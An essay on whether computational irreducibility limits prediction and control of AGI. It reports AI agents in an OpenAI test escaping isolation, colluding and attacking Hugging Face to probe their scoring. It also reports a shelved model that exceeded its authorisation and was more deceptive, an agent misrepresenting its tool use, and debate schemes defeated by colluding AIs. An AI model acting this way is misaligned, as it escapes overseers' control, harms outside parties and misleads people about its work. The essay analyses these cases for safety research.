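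Training changes the weights in ways the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may become less accurate once the weights are no longer random. For networks with one hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, the Alignment Research Center had made partial progress in 2025 but had no complete solution.

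In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". The final phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and has a deadline of 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

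The results so far show that an average over inputs can have a large shortcut in untrained networks. Whether this extends to a language model depends on the least developed part of the programme. The *Mike's-Eye View*, which gives one researcher's views rather than the group's, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag" (Alignment Research Center).

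### Hard in the worst case

Some questions about networks are provably hard to answer with a method that works for every network. With inputs of 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron can compute "a and b" as ReLU(a + b − 1). "a or b" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and "not a" is 1 − a. A programmer can therefore turn any logical formula into a network of about the same size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

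Deciding whether this network ever outputs 1 is then the same as deciding whether any choice of values makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. Here the proof is an input that makes the network output 1, which can be checked by running the network once. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time, for every such network, whether it ever outputs 1.

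This is a worst-case result, so many particular networks may still be quick to verify. The neuron with the secret combination is easy to verify, and so is a network with few enough inputs to try them all. The proof also concerns only whether a failure exists. How often failures occur can be estimated for any network that someone can run, if a fixed margin of error is acceptable. About 18,000 random runs are enough to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Rates far below that margin are hard to estimate.

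Finding explanations can be hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable under standard assumptions. A circuit here is a subset of the network's neurons that, for example, produces the same output on its own. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 subsets, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Many versions of the search remain intractable even when features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

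They also found that some less ambitious searches are tractable. A researcher can look for a circuit that contains at least one indispensable neuron, rather than the smallest possible circuit. Suppose a network gives the right output with all 1,000 of its neurons and the wrong output with none. If the researcher puts the neurons in any order and keeps only the first k, there must be some k at which removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a k in about ten runs. The resulting circuit might still contain 900 neurons, so it may not explain much. The ten runs also cover only a single input, and checking that a circuit works for every input can again be as hard as verification.

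These theorems don't rule out the circuit tracing that Anthropic's researchers did on Claude, nor do they rule out methods that often succeed. But they do mean that such methods must either exploit something special about trained networks or give up some guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Cryptography gives another reason why weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe in the possibility of *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in polynomial time which one a scrambled version came from. For example, the network with the secret combination gives the same outputs as one that stores only the combination's SHA-256 hash and compares it with the hash of each input. If someone padded the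 two networks to the same size and scrambled them, nobody could tell them apart. Since the hash doesn't reveal the combination, the scrambled network's weights wouldn't either. The Alignment Research Center proposes recording a network's structure as training creates it, before anything can hide it. The "train and explain" conjecture therefore allows the explaining algorithm to use the training seed and about as much time as the training took. A developer who received only the finished weights would not have that record.

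## What developers foresaw and what they learned by running their systems

Companies release language models without proofs like those Gross and colleagues wrote for their small transformers. But developers do make forecasts about full-sized models, and comparing those forecasts with what happened shows how well coarse-grained prediction works in practice.

### Average loss and particular behaviours

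The most dependable forecasts concern loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1 and about 0.69 if p is a half. As developers use more computation for training, the average loss on new text falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

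where C is the amount of computation and developers fit the constants L₀, a and b to small training runs. A formula like this is called a scaling law. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation reduces the part of the loss above L₀ by 11%. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's average loss before they train it, using a small fraction of the computation. This is a shortcut to one fact about the outcome of training, although nobody knows a shortcut to the model's individual parameters.

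Average loss is a poor guide to particular behaviours. Suppose two models are identical except that one gives dangerous instructions for one prompt in a million. Even if their losses on that response differed by 10 per token, their averages over a million responses of equal length would differ by only 0.00001. A scaling law would have to be implausibly accurate to distinguish them.

### Forecasting the riskiest of 100,000 prompts

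Rare behaviours need a different kind of forecast. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a popular model answers billions of prompts, so much rarer failures can still occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt once. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, a single pass of the network over the sentence gives this probability, so researchers can measure a chance of one in 100 million without running the model 100 million times.

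The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how many prompts it takes, on average, to find one that risky.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 test prompts would then expect that, among 100,000 prompts from users, at least one would elicit a failure one time in ten.

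Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

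They also forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.05, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

The method covers increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of prompts. Like the rule of three, it assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two sets of prompts differ.

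### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared forecasts made before a release with what happened afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Their forecast is how often a grading model finds each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they run the same grading model on real conversations with the new model.

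The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 84% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

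But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer than that assumption for only three of the nine kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but for eight of the 11 whose rates changed more.

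The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the software in the simulation and the software that users had. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about a factor of 2.5. Engineers can reduce such errors by making the simulation match the users' software more closely.

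Tests based on real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

The new model does all the computation for every simulated response, so these simulations are not a shortcut in the sense of the no-shortcut premise. They save computation by running a sample instead of every conversation, so they usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

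Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and networks outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate those systems' responses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of OpenAI's agents did cause such harm. The company was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work in an environment isolated from the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

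The staff had therefore considered that an agent might try to reach outside systems, which is one reason for the isolation. They had not expected agents on separate tasks to cooperate. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Several signs came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed them or failed to act on them, and the company's own account supports this:

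| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages, and forbidden internet access, during training | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
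| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI learned the rest by reviewing records of training and testing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the discussion. During one of the training runs for the main model, agents had begun to probe systems outside their task more often, and serious unauthorised communication had also become more frequent.

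Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They already had a way to produce the required answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. It did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

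METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they admit these AI agents were often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

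### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September, internal tests revealed problems with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release in October. OpenAI shelved the model because it did not meet the company's standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and adds that press reports did not identify them.

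The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds. OpenAI had already identified persistence as a contributor to the July attack, so its staff had some reason to expect that a more persistent model would be more likely to exceed its bounds.

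To make this decision, OpenAI only had to find that certain kinds of behaviour were too common in tests, without predicting any particular action. Because the model was never released, nobody can check whether it would have behaved the same way with users.

The two cases also show that whether testing a system is safe depends on where the system runs. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra informed a decision before release, while in July the damage happened during the test.

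### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

OpenAI's failure to foresee the July attack doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen it. The company explains that some tasks were impossible, the isolation depended on software with undiscovered flaws, and staff who saw early signs did not escalate them far enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had programs that monitored agents' written reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. Fixing any of these problems would not require predicting an agent's exact actions.

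The exact course of the attack may well have been impossible to predict without running the agents, because hundreds of them were responding to each other's messages and a small change in one message could have sent the group after a different target. But a useful warning required predicting only that agents stuck on impossible tasks were likely to break the rules and share what they found. OpenAI had seen agents do both in May.

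Park could cite the incident as support for his view that an AGI must run in its exact environment before anyone can predict it, since the cooperation depended on surroundings that no test of a single agent would have reproduced. But the signs seen in May came from training runs on unrelated tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet. The pattern carried over from one environment to another, as a coarse-grained forecast requires.

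Such signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. To judge how useful they were for forecasting, we would need to know how many similar signs came to nothing. Similar signs may be common, since The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But after studying the incident, it had improved its monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour, so that result is weak evidence of how they would handle a new type. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

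Better evidence for irreducibility would be a case where developers knew everything about the system and its surroundings, tried good prediction methods, and still could not learn the broad outcome without running everything. In July, OpenAI did not know about the flaws in its isolation and had not applied the monitoring it already had.

### Safety cases before training

After the attack, OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August. In September it proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical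 industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development, including training, as well as deployment.

A safety case written before training has to rest on predictions of what kinds of systems the training might produce, because there is no finished model to test and no trained parameters to study. Scaling laws help predict average loss, and tests of smaller models give some idea of the new model's abilities, but particular behaviours may appear only during the run.

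Developers could more easily make the argument about the model's surroundings. They could argue that whatever the training produces will stay inside its environment, and that monitors will detect dangerous behaviour in time for people to stop the run. They could also divide the training into stages and test the model after each one, so that each forecast only has to hold until the next test. OpenAI does something similar at a later point. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

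Such an argument requires an upper limit on what the model will be able to do, but not a fine-grained prediction. The monitors also have to work quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but that the run did not stop for about two and a half hours. A safety case that relied on stopping the run would have to show that an agent could do no serious harm in that time.

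## Whether computational cost helps or hinders control

If running a human-level AGI takes a lot of computation, and no shortcut can predict exactly what it will do, then developers would need a lot of computation to find out. Whether they would also lose control of it depends on how much control relies on predictions that take little computation, and on how limits on computation affect the AGI itself.

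### Running a copy first

An irreducible system can still be predicted, but predicting it takes about as much computation as running it. A developer who can afford to run an AGI once can usually afford to run it twice, and an identical copy given the same input will produce the same output. With a language model, the copy also needs the same random numbers for choosing tokens and has to do its arithmetic in the same order, since rounding differences can change which token it picks when the choice is close. A 10,000-token run of Mistral Large 4 costs about two cents, so predicting the run and then carrying it out costs about four.

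Running a copy of the system to see what it will do takes as long as running the original, so the original has to wait. At 100 tokens per second, the wait for 10,000 tokens is 100 seconds, which is acceptable for drafting a contract but not for steering a car. If the system only writes text, developers don't need a copy, because they can hold back the original's output until someone has read it. A copy is more useful when the system sends messages or changes files as it works, because the copy can do this in an isolated simulation of the system's environment.

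A high cost per run particularly hinders testing, which takes many runs. Three million test runs, which cost about $63,000 at Mistral's price, would cost $3 billion if each run cost $1,000. So an expensive AGI would be harder to control, mainly because developers could afford fewer tests.

The other obstacles to prediction by copying would remain even with unlimited computing power. Nobody can give the copy questions that users haven't thought of yet, or exactly copy the AGI's surroundings if they include the internet and its users. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that the imitated surroundings respond differently enough to change what the agent does next. The copy then follows the original through all 50 steps only about 36% of the time. Park prefers simple limits on an AGI's actions, which avoid this problem because they should hold whichever path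 the AGI takes.

A copy might also behave well because it recognises a test. But a deterministic program can't behave differently in two runs if all its inputs are the same, including the random numbers. If the copy behaves well and the original doesn't, they must have received different inputs, such as a different date or a website that responded oddly. Developers can therefore work on the problem by making the test inputs more like the real ones, as OpenAI did when it replayed users' conversations, and irreducibility doesn't make this harder.

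### Steering without predicting

People control many processes without predicting their details. Imagine a cart on a ridge. Every second, its distance from the middle doubles, and then a gust of wind moves it by up to a millimetre in either direction. If nobody intervenes, an error of one millimetre can grow to more than a kilometre in 20 seconds.

If a controller measures the cart's position every second, to within a millimetre, and pushes the cart back by the distance it measured, the cart is at most one millimetre off after each push. That error doubles to two, and the gust can make it three, so the cart never strays further than three millimetres. The controller uses feedback, which means it measures what has happened and corrects it, and this works even though it can't predict any of the gusts.

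The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly hoped that people would similarly predict the weather's stable processes and control its unstable ones. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, takes the remark from a paraphrase by the physicist Freeman Dyson and notes that von Neumann's exact words are uncertain. Nobody has achieved this kind of control over the weather. A small push can have a large effect on an unstable system, but it is only useful if the controller knows which way the system will move. That direction is obvious for the cart, but working it out for a storm might take a forecast as difficult as the one the controller was trying to avoid.

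### Does a regulator need a model?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to make this requirement general in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

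Suppose it is 10, 20 or 30 degrees outside, and a regulator can change the temperature of a room by any amount. If it adds 10 degrees on cold days, does nothing on mild days and removes 10 on hot ones, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy of its temperature is zero. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always choose their action R from the system's state S by a fixed rule, R = h(S), with no randomness. They call such a regulator a model of the system because each state of the system corresponds to one of the regulator's actions.

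Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that this theorem is an obstacle to reliable probabilistic forecasts about an AGI. If a regulator that keeps an AGI safe must be a model of it, and a model of an intelligent system must be about as complex as the system, then the regulator would also need a regulator.

But the theorem's "model" can be very crude. The one for the room is a table with three rows, which doesn't explain why the weather changes. If the room were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 degrees without regulation, the best regulator would do nothing, and by the theorem's definition it would still be a model of the weather. A regulator that kept the room at 50 degrees every day would also count as good, because entropy measures only how consistent the outcome is.

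John Wentworth made similar criticisms in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version of the theorem. In his set-up, the regulator observes the system and stores information about it in a limited memory before receiving a goal. If the possible goals are varied enough, the memory has to keep everything the observations reveal about the system's state. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But developers who know in advance which outcomes they want to prevent don't face this uncertainty about goals. A firewall that blocks all outgoing email treats every state of the AGI alike, so it needs no model of the AGI's reasoning.

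### Where feedback fails

If the controller on the ridge took a reading every 20 seconds instead of every second, the cart could be more than a kilometre off before the first correction. Feedback therefore has to be fast compared with the process it corrects. OpenAI's training run took roughly two and a half hours to stop on 20 September, and an agent that acts many times a minute can do a lot in that time.

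Correcting errors after they occur works for a chatbot's wrong answer, which a company can retract, but not when the first error is irreversible, as when a system helps someone release a virus. Feedback also corrects only what is measured. A thermostat in a cupboard keeps only the cupboard at the right temperature, and people who rate an AI's answers correct only the faults they notice. If an AGI hid its actions, the measurements would be wrong, and measuring more often would not help.

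Correcting an AGI after release also depends on the AGI accepting correction, which should be established beforehand. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, recounts a result about the "off-switch game", in which a robot can disable its own off switch or leave a person free to use it. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Carrying out the plan without waiting is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 on average if the person stops only bad plans, so the robot does better by leaving the switch working.

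The benefit disappears if the robot is certain about the plan's value, or if it doesn't treat the person's decision as evidence about that value. Whether an AGI would accept correction therefore depends on its goals and beliefs, not on how much computation it uses.

### Checking an answer without finding it

Developers can also control a system by acting on its answers only after checking them, and checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. For example, the number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying primes in order means ruling out 168 before reaching 1,009, but checking the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication. The gap widens for longer numbers. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core, while a computer can multiply the two factors in a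 tiny fraction of a second.

The same gap can work against developers. The person who chose the secret combination could trigger the network at any time, but nobody else could write a test that triggers it, because the network stores only the combination's hash.

Safety claims also often have no known short proof. Anyone can check that a particular input makes a network fail, but no one knows of a general way to give a similarly short proof that no input does.

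One way to check such claims is an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

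PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier that tosses coins and runs in polynomial time can check any claim in this class, with at most a tiny chance of error. The class includes "no input makes this network output 1" for networks that take inputs of 0 or 1 and can encode any logical formula.

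This would be a strong guarantee for an AGI, but the prover may need exponentially many steps, and the claim must be mathematically exact. Nayebi adds that the theorem no longer holds when the verifier has to consult human judgement as a black box. The usual proof turns the computation into algebra, which isn't possible for a person's judgement of whether a plan is harmful.

### Two AIs and a judge

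In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using two AIs instead of a single prover. Each argues for a different answer, and training rewards whichever persuades a human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

Suppose a program starts with a 20-digit number and applies a fixed rule to it a million times, with no shortcut to the result. Two AIs report different final numbers. The judge asks both for the number after step 500,000. If their answers match, a disagreement must begin in the second half; otherwise, one must begin in the first half. Each further question halves the range. After 20 questions, one step is left, and the AIs agree on the number before it but not the number after it. The judge works out that step and learns which AI is wrong.

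This works even if the program is irreducible. At least one of the AIs still had to carry out all million steps, as irreducibility requires, but the person who needed the answer carried out only one. Developers can therefore learn the result of a computation while doing far less computing than it requires, if they can get someone else to run it and have a way to catch lies.

Extending this to questions that people care about requires more assumptions. In the original theory, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But Nayebi objects that this leaves out tasks an AI can do efficiently without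 being able to write down its reasoning in a form that people can check in a reasonable time. The judge's answers to the small questions also have to be correct and unbiased.

A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can tell where the mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to win. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks one at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

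*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this. One debater splits the claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how probable each one is. The first debater then picks an estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. The second debater can therefore express doubt about an argument without finding the exact mistake. The guarantee assumes that small errors in these probabilities don't change the overall answer much. An argument that depends on every one of a thousand steps would fail this condition.

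All these schemes also assume that at least one debater tries to expose the other. If both report the same false number after a million steps, the judge sees no disagreement and has nothing to narrow down. In July, OpenAI's agents on separate tasks cooperated although nobody had told them to, so developers can't assume that AIs will act as rivals. Debate also tests only an AI's answers, so an AI that wins debates honestly might still act badly when nobody asks it a question.

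### How long agreement takes

Nayebi studies a more general kind of exchange, in which people and AIs send each other messages until they roughly agree about how good an outcome is. The participants start with different priors, the probabilities they assign before exchanging any messages. They succeed on a task if their estimates end up within ε of each other with a probability above 1 − δ. With M tasks, N participants and at most D possible states of the world per task, the number of messages they need is at most of order

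MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For one person, one AI and one task, this limit is roughly D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. If the person and the AI shared a prior, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would give about 1/(δε²), however many states there are. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, about 2,000 messages are enough if they share a prior. If they don't, and the world is described by 100 yes-or-no facts, D is 2^100 and the limit is about 10^30.

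That figure is an upper bound, so fewer messages might be enough. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that no method can avoid the slowdown as the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially. The participants in the main result are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited and their messages are noisy, agreement takes exponentially longer.

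The number of states depends on how finely the participants describe the world. If only 20 yes-or-no facts matter for safety, D is about a million, which two computers could handle. Nayebi also lists avoiding this explosion in the number of states as one way to make alignment more feasible. His result is a strong argument against trying to agree with an AGI about everything, but a much weaker one against agreeing on a short list of things it must not do.

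### Hard problems as walls

Problems that are too hard for every computer are too hard for an AGI too. The programmer Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, finds this reassuring in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that "intelligence" has no exact definition from which anyone could prove what an AI can do, while computational complexity theory defines hardness exactly for every possible program. His examples include planning the shortest route through many cities and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Both are NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case efficiently, however intelligent its designer.

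Adams recommends using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Even if nobody builds these barriers, he expects AIs to run into hard problems as often as people do. He accepts that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and he doesn't claim to know how to turn cryptography into a complete method of AI safety.

Gwern had already answered an older version of this argument by the technologist Ramez Naam, who thought that steeply rising difficulty would prevent a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Gwern argued that hardness results limit exact, general methods in the worst case, and that an agent rarely needs such a method. For example, programs have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. That difference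 would hardly matter to a delivery company or an AGI planning deliveries.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would be expected to score about 94% of the points against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Komodo can't play perfect chess, which may be out of reach for any computer, but it only has to play better than its opponent. Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point, that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect methods if those methods were better than ours.

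Cryptography is the best example for Adams's view, because its designers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. If a company's computers carry out dangerous commands only with a signature protected by a 128-bit key, an AGI that made a billion billion guesses per second would need about ten trillion years to try every key, so the amount of computation required directly helps control.

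But attackers seldom guess keys. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption without breaking it, such as tapping cables, planting flaws in software and obtaining keys through legal orders. An AGI could likewise deceive someone who holds a key. In the comments under *10 quick takes about AGI*, the essay's author expects some codes to resist even a superintelligence but sees little protection in that, because an AI powerful enough to take people and their computers apart doesn't need to read their encrypted files. That example assumes abilities far beyond a human-level AGI's, but people already exploit the weak points Gwern lists.

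The computation an AGI needs to think could be a more useful limit. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP per second, could run 100,000 systems at once if each needed one chip's worth of computation, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If each needed 10^21 FLOP per second, the data centre could run only one, at a tenth of human speed. Such a system would find it hard to copy itself secretly, and people could stop it by cutting the power to one building. If the cost premise is true, an AGI would be easier to contain as well as more expensive to test, though better methods keep lowering the computation a given ability needs.

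### Wolfram's trade-off

Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that nobody can guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad if its behaviour, or that of its environment, is irreducible. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation. In Mangu-Ward's interview *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he adds that an AI restricted to what people want and can predict "can't do very much".

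However, Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict even though they can't predict the whole system. His example is an automaton whose leftmost cell is always black. A safety guarantee could be such a pocket, as with a program that does any computation a user enters but never sends an email. That program gives up access to email but no computing power, so the trade-off applies to predicting everything, not to every form of control. But having infinitely many predictable features doesn't guarantee that any of them is useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld, for example, found one of little use when they proved that the pattern 01010 never reappears under Rule 110.

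Wolfram's own description of neural networks also limits how far the trade-off applies. He writes that data in most of them "ripples once through", which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. In 2023 he thought that ChatGPT did almost exclusively shallow computation in practice, even though it fed its own text back into itself. He thought human brains specialise in shallow computation too. Reasoning models have since begun feeding much more text back into themselves. But if he is right about brains, an AGI could match people at many tasks without much irreducible computation, and restricting it to reducible behaviour would limit its abilities less than the interview suggests.

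He expects people to live with AIs as they live with the weather, unable to predict much of it but able to arrange their lives so that surprises don't matter too much. But unlike the weather, an AGI with a goal might look for the weakest point in whatever stands in its way, and the comparison leaves out this difference, which affects control.

He proposes an "AI constitution", a set of principles for AIs that run much of the world, and acknowledges that people can't foresee all its consequences, however carefully they write it. Human legal systems deal with this by amending laws when something goes wrong, but he sees no room for amendments if AIs run everything autonomously. People would then lose control because they had given up feedback, which they could keep even if the AIs were irreducible.

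Wolfram even sees irreducibility as a protection against domination by a single AI. He argues that for any achievement we can specify, some other program does better, so there can be no ultimate winner and the result will be an ecosystem of AIs. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues have a similar hope for competition. But a better program can be possible without anyone running it. Wolfram accepts that one system might dominate in the shorter term, which is long enough to do permanent harm.

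### The discussion with Yudkowsky

Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed these questions for more than four hours in November 2024. According to the podcast's own summary, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because it is hard to align and may develop goals that differ from human values. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AIs would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour Yudkowsky fears. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) reports that Wolfram said he had long been used to computers that were smarter than he was, and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

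Yudkowsky's fear is compatible with irreducibility because he predicts the outcome without predicting each step. He expects a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal to remove people, because they are in its way or made of material it could use. Similarly, we can predict that AlphaZero will win a game without knowing which moves it will play.

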